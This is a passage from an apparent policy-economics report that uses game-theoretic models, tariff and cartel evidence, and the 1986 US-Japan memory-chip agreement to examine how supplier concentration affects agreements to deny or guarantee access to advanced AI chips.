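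The condition also relies on a punishment that real suppliers might not carry out. A permanent price war hurts the punishers too, so after a while all the suppliers would gain by cooperating again, and a supplier that expects this has less to fear from cheating. The temptation to cheat also varies. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements in which political pressures change after governments sign, and only the government under pressure knows how strong it is. The others then cannot easily tell a real emergency from an excuse. If a government licensed a forbidden chip sale "to save jobs", its partners would have the same difficulty judging whether the reason was real.

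### Refusing a buyer instead of sharing a profit

The members of a supply-denial agreement earn nothing from the buyer they refuse. Their benefit is security. The buyers in the earlier example would bring a monopolist a profit of 1,600 per period. Suppose each supplier's government values continued denial at s per period. A supplier that breaks ranks is the only seller while the others hold back, so it earns the full 1,600, but the security benefit disappears for everyone. After k periods the others notice and start selling too, and competition removes the profit. Each government prefers to keep the agreement if

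s ≥ 1,600 × (1 − δᵏ).

With a δ of 0.9, s has to be at least 160 if the other governments notice a violation after one period, and about 550 if they take four periods. The number of suppliers no longer appears in the formula, but it still matters because every government has to meet the condition, and a larger group is more likely to include one that sees little danger in the buyer.

A sole supplier has no rivals to compete its profit away, so it would keep earning 1,600 in every period after the breach, and the security benefit s has to be at least 1,600. With quick detection, that is ten times the benefit required with two suppliers. Pressure from outside the market can make up the difference, such as an ally's threat to withhold something else.

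Limited capacity weakens this contrast. A sole supplier with a full order book gains little from another customer, and several suppliers with no spare capacity cannot quickly compete away a cheat's profit.

### Why denial and access respond differently

Denying a buyer chips requires every supplier at just one production step to refuse, while giving the buyer access requires a willing supplier at every step. For example, suppose a chip passes through three steps, with one supplier at the first, three at the second and ten at the third. Suppliers at the same step are interchangeable, and each supplier independently has a 10% chance of breaking its promise, whether it promised to refuse the buyer or to serve it.

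For denial, the chance that all the suppliers comply is 0.9 at the first step, 0.9³ or about 0.73 at the second, and 0.9¹⁰ or about 0.35 at the third. Denial fails only if there is a defector at all three steps:

1 − (0.10 × 0.27 × 0.65) ≈ 0.98.

Access requires at least one willing supplier at each step. The chance of that is 0.9 at the first step, 0.999 at the second and almost 1 at the third, so the chance of access through the whole chain is about 0.90. Almost all of the risk comes from the first step, which has only one supplier.

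Adding a second, equally reliable supplier at the first step lowers the chance of successful denial slightly, to just under 97%, and raises the chance of access to about 99%. A buyer that fears being cut off therefore gains much from one extra supplier, while the organisers of a denial agreement lose little as long as they can still close another step.

These figures assume that suppliers decide separately, but one government may control several steps, or a single trade deal may change several governments' policies at once. Suppose half of each supplier's risk of defecting comes from such a common cause, so there is a 5% chance that they all defect together.

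| | Denial succeeds | Access succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 98% | 90% |
| Independent decisions, second supplier at the first step | 97% | 99% |
| Half of the risk in common | 95% | 90% |
| Half of the risk in common, second supplier at the first step | 94% | 95% |
| All suppliers decide alike | 90% | 90% |

Correlation weakens denial because the three steps no longer back one another up. It leaves access with a sole supplier almost unchanged, but makes a second supplier much less valuable, because a second source that answers to the same government as the first gives a buyer little protection. The United States has legal means of influencing several steps of the actual supply chain, including the Dutch EUV machines, so the rows with common risk are probably more realistic than the first two.

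### What each necessary supplier can demand

Suppliers have to settle the terms of an agreement before any of them can break it. If a deal is worth 100 to the whole group and needs all three members, each can threaten to stay out unless it gets most of the 100, so their demands could total as much as 300. Patience does not make it easier to agree on terms and may make it harder, because a supplier that expects the terms to last for many years has more reason to hold out for good ones.

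In a denial agreement, the host of a sole supplier has only a limited veto, because withholding any one essential input is enough to deny chips. If the host of the sole lithography supplier asks too much, the organisers can restrict high-bandwidth memory instead, though three firms in two countries would have to agree. An assured-access agreement has to cover every essential input, since a buyer with plenty of memory still needs a processor, so the host of any sole supplier can block the whole deal.

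Inequality also weakens enforcement after an agreement is signed. If a large country fares better in a tariff war than under free trade, the threat of another tariff war will not keep it in an agreement. Likewise, a government that hosts a chokepoint might promise access to a buyer that has little to sell but offers investment or political support. The government would lose little if the buyer later withdrew that investment or support.

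### How third countries can restrain a strong supplier

A weak buyer may need other countries to punish a breach on its behalf. *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi 1999) models three countries that trade with one another in pairs and repeatedly choose their import barriers. It compares the case where only the victim learns of a violation with the case where an institution like the WTO tells all three countries.

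The institution makes no difference if power is balanced within each pair of countries. It helps if one partner would lose less from a trade war than the other, because third countries can then add their own sanctions to the victim's. Suppose a strong country would gain 10 by breaking its promise to a weak one, which could inflict a loss of at most 4 in retaliation. The strong country would still gain 6 from the breach. If a third country could inflict a loss of 8, the combined threat of 12 would prevent the breach, though the third country would only need to threaten 6. Maggi finds that third-country sanctions should be no harsher than necessary if monitoring is slightly imperfect and punishing hurts third countries slightly more than it hurts the victim. These sanctions are needed only when a strong country violates its agreement with a weak one.

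He acknowledges that his evidence from real disputes is anecdotal. In 1951 the United States illegally restricted dairy imports, most of which came from the Netherlands. According to a history that he quotes, the other members threatened everything they could, including the collapse of the trade agreement. But he notes that the WTO's members had never imposed explicit collective sanctions. Their absence could mean either that the threat of sanctions worked or that no such threat existed.

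Third-party enforcement is harder for chips because third countries often depend on the same supplier as the victim. In Maggi's model, the third country trades different goods with the offender, so it can restrict that trade without losing access to the disputed goods. A government that imports American accelerators for its own data centres, by contrast, would risk its next delivery by helping another buyer. The countries best placed to restrain the United States are those that supply it with something scarce, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, but all three are its security partners and have other reasons not to confront it.

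In one extension of Maggi's model, a government can block an investigation. The scheme can still work if the institution can announce the refusal, because other governments can then punish the refusal itself. A use-limit agreement could likewise treat refusing inspectors access to a data centre as a breach, so that they would not have to prove what was inside.

### How many governments would join

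The models so far assume that an agreement's members are already set. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would sign a pollution agreement if each could stay out and still benefit from the cleaner air. A simplified version of his model shows the problem.

In a simple example, ten countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. A country that does so gives up 2.5 and provides every country, including itself, with a benefit of 1. No country acts alone, because it would give up 2.5 for a benefit of 1. A group of three would act, because each member's restraint brings the group a combined benefit of 3. If one of the three left, the other two would stop, because each one's restraint would then bring the pair only 2. The country that left would lose its net gain of 0.5, so all three stay. In a group of four, however, a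 member can leave knowing that the other three will continue, which saves it 2.5 and loses it only 1. The agreement therefore settles at three members, who gain 0.5 each, while the seven outsiders gain 3 each. The total gain is 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten had joined. The result is similarly bleak in Barrett's more detailed original model, where a self-enforcing agreement attracts many members only if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

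Supplier concentration changes this result. If only three countries make chips and only their restraint matters, the stable group of three includes every country the agreement needs. None of them can free ride, because the agreement would collapse if any one of them left. The same veto that lets a supplier hold up a deal therefore also gives it a reason to stay in.

Having few suppliers does not help if restraint is too expensive. If restraint cost each supplier 3.5, the three suppliers would refuse to act, because each one's restraint would bring them only 3 together, even though it would bring the world 10. The other seven countries would have to pay them to act. A safety agreement could have this problem if most of the people it protects live in countries that make no chips.

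Suppliers can also use access to chips to persuade other countries to join the agreement. In the first version of the example, an outsider would lose 2.5 and gain 1 by joining, so it stays out unless doing so causes it some other loss of at least 1.5. Losing access to advanced chips could easily be that harmful. But the suppliers would then have to refuse customers that had done nothing except stay out, and each supplier would again be tempted to fill the orders that the others refused.

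### How coercive power falls when an alternative appears

Many governments that have restricted chip sales did so under pressure from the United States, and none of the models above covers such pressure. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country, or hegemon, that can threaten to withhold goods or services from foreign firms unless they do what it asks. A firm complies if it would lose less by obeying than by losing access. The hegemon's power over a firm is the gap between what the firm earns with the hegemon's inputs and what it could earn without them.

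A threat is stronger if it covers several inputs at once. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a hegemon can use such joint threats to act as a global enforcer, making possible some deals that would otherwise fail because the parties could not trust one another. This resembles Maggi's transfer of sanctions from one relationship to another, but with the strongest country in charge. A hegemon could use joint threats to keep smaller suppliers in a denial agreement, but this mechanism provides no one to enforce the agreement against the hegemon.

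To measure power, Clayton and colleagues calculate what happens to the price of a foreign input when the hegemon withdraws its share. If it controls a share ω of what the buyer imports, the price rises by a factor of

[1 / (1 − ω)]^[1/(σ − 1)].

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers from different countries. The study uses 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. It has no estimate for chips. The table applies the formula to several shares and measures power as the logarithm of the price factor, scaled so that a 99% share scores 100.

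| Share of imports controlled | Price factor, σ = 6 | Price factor, σ = 1.78 | Power (99% share = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | about 370 | 100 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 | 65 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 | 50 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 | 41 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 8 | 35 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 15 |

When an alternative grows from 1% to 10% of imports, the coalition's power halves. Growth from 10% to 20% removes a further 15 points, so the first rival sales reduce the coalition's power the most. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger write that a medium-sized economy with access to an alternative of 10% can withstand much of the coercion, and that leverage falls quickly once control drops to 85%. The formula supports the direction of these claims more than their strength, since a coalition whose control falls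 from 95% to 85% still keeps almost two thirds of its power.

The same calculation shows how much power a coalition loses when one member leaves. If three equal suppliers control 99% of imports and one leaves, the coalition's share falls to 66% and its power to 23 on the scale in the table. With ten equal suppliers, its power falls only to 48. A member can therefore do far more damage by leaving a small coalition than a large one, and the size of that damage is another measure of the veto.

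The measure differs from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, although Albert Hirschman devised that index to show how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Three allied suppliers that always act together have as much coercive power as a single supplier with their combined share, even though their index is much lower. The number of suppliers affects how hard it is to keep them acting together.

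The model assumes that the target economy is small enough to buy what it needs from the alternative supplier without driving up the price, but China is far too large for that. A rival source with a tenth of the world's output could meet the needs of many medium-sized countries, but not those of a country that wanted a third of the world's output. The formula also assumes that buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, at a suitable price, but some uses may need speed or efficiency that no number of slow chips provides. Both points suggest that power over a large buyer falls more slowly than the table indicates.

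Domestic production limits how much a coalition of foreign suppliers can raise prices. The full version of the formula allows buyers to switch to home suppliers, though less easily than between foreign ones. Using the study's values for goods, a country that already spends a tenth of its chip budget at home would see the overall price rise by a factor of about 3.2 even if the coalition controlled every foreign source. Without home production, the price would be infinite. The magazine article reports that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research and development at home.

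### Why a dominant supplier might limit itself

A country that expects coercion has reason to build its own alternative, even an inferior one. In the model, each government ignores the harm its withdrawal does to others, so together they split the world economy more than is good for any of them. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by committing to demand less, because other countries then keep buying from it and its power lasts longer. On this view, a credible promise of access to American chips would serve both American interests and the buyer's.

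The model assumes that the hegemon can make such a commitment, for example through an international organisation, but does not explain what would stop the hegemon from breaking it. In a repeated game, the prospect of losing future sales could do so. Suppose the host of a sole supplier earns 100 a year while it keeps its promise. If it exploits the buyer, it earns 100 + g a year until the buyer has built an alternative and stops buying from it altogether. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and an alternative that takes three years to build, the host gains from breaking its promise only if g is more than about 270. If the alternative takes ten years, a g of 54 is enough.

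A delay before punishment has the same effect as a delay in detection. Everyone would notice at once if a government cut off a buyer, but the buyer's response might take a decade. This weakens promises of assured access at the steps that are hardest to copy. A modest rival supplier that was ready to expand would make those promises more believable, but it would also weaken an agreement to deny access.

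### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, models a bargain in which one side shares technology and the other holds back. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the model, two states race towards a decisive advance in AI, which will take an unknown number of discoveries. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leading state can share some of its knowledge.

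In the cooperative outcome, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. A laggard that is very close prefers to race, because it might win, while a leader that is very far ahead may see no reason to share. In one numerical example from Stafford and Trager's draft, the two cooperate if the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard breaks the deal, and if it is three or more, the leader does. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help. When the penalty for losing the race is reduced from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader no longer shares at any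 gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

The draft also explains why paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under cash payments, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader then stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, the leader foresees that, and the deal unravels from the end. Sharing knowledge prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate.

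Chips fall between knowledge and cash. A buyer keeps the chips it has received, and with them some of its ability to race, but they age and need replacing. Rented computing power is closer to cash, since the provider can switch it off and the customer learns little about how to make chips. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use its technology remotely without revealing how it works, but they do not model this. Their reasoning implies that the arrangement would be fragile if the knowledge gap kept growing.

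Cooperation in the model can survive imperfect monitoring. In one extension the laggard can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. Cooperation holds in both for some parameter values, for example if accidents would do great damage or the decisive advance is likely to be far off. The draft adds that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice. That argument applies better to buying new chips than to using chips a state already owns.

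Other assumptions in the model fit advanced chips poorly. The leader in the model owns what it shares, whereas the United States cannot promise a steady supply of accelerators without Taiwan's foundries and South Korea's memory. Sharing reduces accidents in the model because the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested, but a processor can be used for reckless experiments as easily as for safe ones. The deal also restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues towards the decisive advance and its accidents still harm both sides. The bargain is therefore closer to assured access in return for restraint than to a use limit that binds everyone.

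The model also leaves out the main effect of a chokepoint, which is that chip suppliers can slow the laggard's own research by refusing to sell. The leader in the model can withhold knowledge but cannot slow that research. A successful denial agreement would widen the gap, perhaps until the laggard no longer posed a threat and the leader saw no need to offer it anything. If a government then wanted to trade chips for restraint, its earlier controls would have removed much of its own reason to keep the bargain, and the laggard would have grounds to doubt any promise of future supply.

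## What statistical studies of tariffs and cartels show about concentration

The models explain why having few suppliers could help or hinder an agreement, but not how large the effects are. There is no binding limit on compute to study, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Tariff negotiations show which governments join agreements, and cartels and trade disputes offer some evidence about who complies with them.

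### The most-favoured-nation rule and free riding

Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all the others. The main exception is for free-trade areas and customs unions, whose members may give each other better terms. Suppose Japan opens its market to American beef in exchange for a lower US tariff on cameras. The lower tariff then applies to South Korean cameras too, although South Korea gave nothing in return. Each exporting country therefore has a reason to let another do the bargaining.

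Bown (2004), in *Trade policy under the GATT/WTO*, found evidence that defendants in trade disputes also opened their markets to exporters that had taken no part in the dispute. Governments have sometimes tried to keep a concession for one partner by defining the product very narrowly. Ludema and Mayda (2005), in *Do Countries Free Ride on MFN?*, a draft of an article published in 2009, give the example of Germany, which in 1904 cut its tariff on Swiss mountain cattle of certain colours, provided that they grazed above 800 metres for at least a month a year.

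Economists disagree about how much free riding the rule causes. Bagwell and Staiger argue that a reciprocal bargain can cancel the outsider's gain. If Japan cuts its own tariff in return, for instance, it may raise the price of something South Korea imports. Ludema and Mayda reply that this works only for some patterns of trade, unless governments can also use policies such as export subsidies, which trade rules generally ban. In an earlier model by Ludema, a country that stays out brings the talks to a temporary halt, and every country takes part for fear of causing one.

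### Why only the largest exporters negotiate

In Ludema and Mayda's model, one country imports a good from several others and cuts its tariff in exchange for payments, which represent concessions on other goods. Each exporter chooses whether to pay. The countries that take part choose whatever tariff is best for them jointly, so they cannot threaten to keep it high just to punish those who stay out.

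In a simple example of the model, an importer acting alone would set a tariff of 10%, and each percentage point costs the exporting countries 10 in total, divided in proportion to their sales. Cutting the tariff by c points costs the importer c²/2, so each further point costs it more than the last. Exporters with a combined market share of Θ gain 10Θ from each point cut, so the group keeps cutting until c = 10Θ. The tariff falls to zero if all the exporters take part, and to 5% if exporters with half the sales do.

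If an exporter with market share θ drops out, the tariff rises by 10θ points, and each point costs the exporter 10θ. It will therefore pay at most 100θ² to take part, which is 25 for an exporter with half the market and 1 for an exporter with a tenth. If every exporter takes part, these maximums add up to 100 times the exporters' Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

The exporters' payments have to cover the importer's loss from cutting its tariff, which is 50Θ², where Θ is the combined share of the exporters who pay. If the exporters' shares are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the two largest will pay up to 34 between them, which covers the 32 that their preferred cut costs the importer. If a third exporter joined them, the group would want a larger cut costing 40.5 but would pay at most 35. The two small exporters therefore stay out and benefit from the cut without paying.

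| Exporters' market shares | HHI | Who negotiates | Resulting tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | Both | 0% |
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 0.36 | The two largest | 2% |
| Four with 25% each | 0.25 | Any two | 5% |
| Ten with 10% each | 0.10 | Any two | 8% |

Two of the rows have four exporters but different tariffs, because large exporters are willing to pay disproportionately more than small ones for a lower tariff. The model also explains the principal supplier rule, an informal WTO practice in which an importer negotiates each tariff with its largest suppliers. Ludema and Mayda prove that a higher HHI leads to a lower tariff when the largest exporter, the largest two, the largest three and so on all hold more of the market than before. The result is not guaranteed for other changes in market shares.

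### Estimates for the United States and other WTO members

Ludema and Mayda tested the prediction on American tariffs in 81 manufacturing sectors. They compared exporter concentration in 1993, when the Uruguay Round of trade talks was nearing its end, with average tariffs in 1995–1999, when governments were phasing in the results. They left countries that had free-trade agreements with the United States out of the concentration index, but controlled for those countries' share of imports. They also controlled for the ratio of domestic output to imports, and let the effect of that ratio differ by industry as a substitute for data on lobbying.

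A rise of 0.1 in the HHI was associated with a tariff about 0.7 percentage points lower. The result held when the study replaced the American concentration figure with the one for exporters to Canada, to reduce the risk that the result reflected American tariffs changing who exported to the United States. In separate data for 1983, concentration predicted lower tariffs but did not predict fewer non-tariff barriers, many of which are exempt from the MFN rule.

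The draft also calculates that American tariffs would have been 96% lower in 1993 without free riding. That figure is much less reliable because it extends the estimated relationship to an HHI of 1 in every sector, and the draft says it may overstate the effect.

Ludema and Mayda's *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* (2010) extended the test to 36 WTO members, counting the European Union as one. If an importer is too small to move world prices, its tariff barely hurts foreign exporters, so they have no reason to offer anything in return for its removal. The predicted effect therefore depends on exporter concentration multiplied by the importer's market power, and concentration should make little difference where that power is low.

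The study covered more than a thousand products for each country and compared tariffs in 1995–2000 with concentration in 1993. It used two measures of importers' market power: estimates of how strongly foreign supply responds to price, and product differentiation, since an exporter of a distinctive product can less easily sell it elsewhere. Both measures gave the same result in the regressions that allowed for other influences on concentration. For products where the importer had high market power, a rise of 0.1 in the HHI lowered the tariff by 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average tariff of 13%. Country by country, the effect was statistically clear for most rich members but not for many developing ones.

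The draft of *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* estimated the effect of negotiations by comparing actual tariffs with those it predicted for an HHI of zero, at which nobody would bargain. It found that negotiations had reduced tariffs by about 20%, and the published version (2013) puts the reduction at 22% to 27%. Even these favourable estimates suggest that negotiators removed only part of the tariffs that governments would have set alone.

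*Dragons, Giants, Elephants and Mice* (Ludema and Mayda, 2015) found that average exporter concentration rose between 1993 and 2012, which should have made a new round of tariff cuts easier. The main cause was the spread of preferential trade agreements. A country that signs one with the importer no longer counts as an MFN exporter, so the concentration index can rise even if nobody's sales change. The earlier American data show a jump in the index in 1995, probably because Mexico was no longer counted after joining a free-trade area with the United States. Growth in emerging economies also concentrated exports of some low-technology products.

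### Rival explanations of tariff ceilings

WTO members negotiate ceilings on their tariffs, known as tariff bindings, and may charge less. Several models explain how high those ceilings are, but they differ in the effect they predict from the importer's market power.

| Explanation | Predicted effect of greater market power on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Governments bargain efficiently | None |
| Small exporters free ride | Higher, but less so if exporters are concentrated |
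| Exporters lobby and negotiations are costly | Lower, where governments charge the full ceiling |
| Governments are unsure of future political pressure | Lower at low and medium levels of market power; none at high levels |

In the last explanation, a government wants to be able to raise tariffs if a domestic industry runs into trouble. Negotiators can allow a high ceiling if the importer cannot move world prices, because raising tariffs would then do foreigners little harm. An importer with market power would do them more harm, so they insist on a lower ceiling.

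Beshkar and Lee's 2017 draft, *How Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?*, combines this explanation with free riding and tests both. It separates products on which governments had always charged the full tariff ceiling since 1995 from products on which they had sometimes charged less. Where governments had sometimes charged less, ceilings fell as the importer's market power rose, as the uncertainty model predicts. Where they had always charged the full ceiling, ceilings rose with market power, which fits free riding, and this effect was weaker when exporters were more concentrated. The draft concludes that free riding matters, but much less than the wish for flexibility. Their published article, *How does import market power matter for trade agreements?* (2022), also finds more flexibility for products where the importer has less market power.

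Beshkar and Lee also criticise the use of product differentiation to measure market power. Consumers are less willing to give up a distinctive product, so taxing it is a more efficient way to help domestic producers, whatever happens to world prices. The tables in their 2017 draft also include a regression that conflicts with the free-riding result. It applied the differentiation measure to a similar group of countries, and a rise of 0.1 in the HHI went with a ceiling about one percentage point *higher*. Unlike Ludema and Mayda's regression, it did not control for all the differences between countries, so the reversal may reflect countries that happen to have both few suppliers and high ceilings. Even so, the estimated benefit of concentration depends heavily on the method.

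High tariff ceilings also make compliance easy. In the draft's full sample of 54 countries, the average ceiling was about 28%, and governments charged less than the ceiling on 78% of the products that had one. Those governments kept their promises without giving anything up. Similarly, a cap on compute set well above a state's plans would produce equally good compliance figures without restraining the state.

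Commitments can also become outdated. Jakubik, Keck and Piermartini (2023), in *Trade Policy Implications of a Changing World*, point out that tariff promises reflect the market power countries had when they negotiated, and that power changes as economies grow. Jestrab (2024), in *Importer market power and preferential trade agreements*, studied 39 bilateral deals and found larger tariff cuts where the importer had more market power, which offers some support for the idea that market power drives the bargaining.

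### How long cartels last

A cartel resembles a supply-denial agreement more than a tariff cut does, because its members have promised to sell less. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed statistical studies and case histories covering many industries. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but they fell into two groups, those that broke down early and those that lasted far longer.

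Cheating ended some cartels, but the entry of new producers and the need to revise the agreement when demand or costs changed were greater difficulties. In theory, the number of firms is one of the main influences on collusion, but the evidence on concentration was mixed. Some cartels with many members survived with the help of a trade association that collected data and settled disputes. Cartels can also increase concentration, so finding a durable cartel in a concentrated industry does not show which came first.

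Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), examined international cartels that antitrust authorities had prosecuted, and separated those the authorities ended from those that collapsed through defection, disagreement or the entry of new competitors. Cartels that had arranged in advance to compensate members when sales shifted were less likely to collapse. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may have been a sign that the cartel was already failing. The firms' financial condition, used as a measure of their patience, affected survival, but market interest rates did not.

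These samples consist mostly of detected cartels. If authorities have a 15% chance of detecting a cartel each year, they will find 15% of those that would collapse after one year and 80% of those that would otherwise last for ten. Short-lived cartels are then under-represented, which makes cartels look more durable than they are. Prosecution also ends some cartels that would have continued, which makes cartels look less durable. In concentrated industries, two or three firms may manage to keep prices high without meeting or leaving evidence, so the data could be missing the industries where cooperation is easiest.

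*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal, using a statistical model that allows for years in which nobody recorded whether a cartel existed. It finds that cartels tended to persist once formed and had spread to almost all the industries by the end of the period. A supply-denial agreement among governments is more like these cartels than like a secret one, because it is legal and antitrust authorities don't threaten it. But a cartel's members profit by selling less, while chip companies that obey a denial agreement usually lose sales.

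### Whether the power to retaliate predicts compliance

Trade disputes give more direct evidence about what happens after a government breaks a promise. *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (Bown, 2004) studies disputes between 1973 and 1998 over excessive import protection. The paper measures success by how much the defendant's imports of the disputed product from the complaining country grew from the year before the dispute to three years after it ended.

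Complainants did better when they bought a larger share of the defendant's exports, which gave them more to threaten. Each extra percentage point of that share was associated with a 2% to 3% increase in the measure of success, and the effect was not limited to complaints by the United States. Bown found only limited evidence that particular legal procedures also helped.

Bown and Reynolds (2017), in *Trade Agreements and Enforcement*, repeated the exercise with 152 pairs of countries in WTO disputes from 1995 to 2009. They measured retaliation capacity by dividing the imports that the complainant could plausibly restrict by the value of the trade in dispute. Imports grew by an average of 11% after a dispute. A one-standard-deviation increase in retaliation capacity raised predicted growth to 28%.

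They also found that when a policy had harmed all exporters, imports grew more if the countries that joined the case supplied a larger share of the market. A typical increase in that share raised predicted growth from 11% to 34%. This is the closest the trade studies come to linking concentration with enforcement, and it supports the view that many small victims have more trouble getting redress than a few large ones.

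Neither estimate is very firm. The retaliation estimate is only about as large as its margin of error, and it weakens when the regression controls for differences between sectors. The concentration estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when the regression controls for differences between countries. Import growth is also an imperfect measure of compliance, since imports can rise because an economy is growing. Imports rose after 63% of the disputes, but grew faster than the defendant's economy after only 58%.

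The data also leave out violations that nobody challenged. Bown (2005) cites evidence from 1973–1994 that governments were more likely to break the rules, rather than use a permitted safeguard, when the partner they harmed had little power over them. If weak countries then do not complain, the recorded disputes understate the importance of power. Those that do complain may have unusually strong cases, which could explain why developing countries saw larger import gains on average than rich ones in Bown and Reynolds's sample. The best-known example of a weak complainant is Antigua and Barbuda, which challenged American restrictions on internet gambling. The case is outside that sample because it concerned services, but Bown and Reynolds consider the islands' lack of retaliatory power an important reason the United States did not comply.

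### How far the results apply to chips

In the tariff studies, an importer's restriction harms exporters, who offer the importer something in return for removing it. With chips, the supplier's restriction harms buyers, so a tariff cut corresponds to an assured-access agreement. By the same reasoning, a few large buyers should find it easier than many small ones to obtain a general promise of supply. But a supplier that makes a separate deal with each buyer, as the United States did with the Emirates, avoids the free-rider problem.

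Supply denial invites free riding even without an MFN rule, because countries outside the agreement share the security benefit. Ludema and Mayda's reasoning still helps to explain who takes part. A government will do most for an agreement if it has much to gain and its participation makes a large difference. In their model, market share determines both, so the HHI predicts the result. At a chokepoint, however, the government that controls the supply may not be the one with the most to gain. The Netherlands hosts the only maker of EUV machines, but the United States, which has none, probably sees a larger military stake in keeping them from China. In such a case, an HHI of 1 shows which government has to agree, but not whether it will want to.

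Small outsiders also threaten a denial agreement more than a tariff agreement. An exporter that free rides on a tariff cut does not undo the cut, but a chip supplier outside a denial agreement can sell to the buyer that the members have refused. Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that even a small alternative source can deprive a coalition of much of its power. The principal supplier rule would therefore be a risky way to choose the members of a denial agreement, because it leaves out small producers.

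The tariff studies measure concentration among exporting countries, so the comparable HHI for cloud infrastructure is the one by home country, 0.52. The cartel studies are about firms, for which the HHI is 0.13. Neither set of results supports a numerical forecast for chips, because a tariff change of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points cannot be converted into a number of processors withheld.

The evidence supports the inference that concentration makes it easier to bring the necessary governments into an agreement, provided that those governments also have a large stake in it. The tariff studies do not show that the members would then comply. The cartel evidence suggests that compliance depends heavily on keeping out new producers and adjusting the terms as conditions change, but it is unclear whether the number of members also matters.

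The dispute studies suggest that compliance depends partly on what the victim can withhold, which is discouraging for a buyer whose supplier breaks a promise of access. Bown and Reynolds's measure of this strength counts the goods that a complainant imports from the offender and could restrict in retaliation. It would probably overstate a chip buyer's strength, because a country that imports many American accelerators would score well, but restricting those imports would worsen the shortage it was complaining about.

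## Earlier agreements that depended on a few suppliers

Statistics on tariffs and cartels average over many products, so they show little about how governments caught a particular breach or what they did next. Four agreements provide some of that detail, and each began with few suppliers, at least when counted by country. In 1986 Japan promised the United States to act against cheap exports of Japanese memory chips. From 1950 to 1994 the Western allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has set conditions on nuclear exports since the 1970s.

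### Price floors for Japanese memory chips

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips a computer uses to hold data while it works. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, reports that American companies making DRAMs for sale to others held all of the US market in 1975 but only 5% in 1986. Irwin (1996) explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that few makers could survive because one company's DRAM could replace another's and a new generation arrived every three or four years, which left a company little time to recover the cost of its research and factories.

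In 1985 six Japanese companies faced American complaints of dumping, which here meant selling below a "fair value" that US officials calculated from production costs. The complaints covered DRAMs and a second type of memory, EPROM, which keeps its contents without power. Early in 1986 the Commerce Department announced provisional duties of about 20% to 109% on the newer DRAMs and up to 188% on EPROMs. These would become final if the two governments did not settle, and Congress was pressing for further sanctions. The governments reached an agreement on 30 July 1986.

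The agreement had three main parts. For sales in the United States, each Japanese company reported its costs and the Commerce Department set it a separate price floor every quarter, so companies with lower costs could still charge less. For sales elsewhere, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, agreed to monitor costs and export prices. The United States insisted on this part because a floor in the United States alone would have raised costs for American computer makers but not for their foreign rivals. It would also have pushed cheap Japanese chips into the other markets where American chipmakers sold. The third part concerned Japan's own market, where foreign companies had 8.5% of sales. In a secret letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that this share would rise to slightly more than 20% within five years, and considered this achievable.

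The agreement's wording caused trouble almost immediately. Japan had agreed to take "appropriate actions" against cheap sales to the United States but only to monitor sales to third countries, and MITI later denied that it had promised to stop cheap sales there. The secrecy of the letter also favoured Japan, because American officials treated the 20% as a commitment but could not produce the text in public, while Japanese officials denied that they had guaranteed any share.

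### Cheating, detection and retaliation

MITI had no legal power to order production cuts. It published forecasts of demand and expected companies to adjust their production to match. It also watched prices through the export licences that companies already needed under CoCom's rules. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, according to *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. Licence applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. An exporter that hid its prices risked a fine or six months in prison, but one that reported a low price could still ship the goods.

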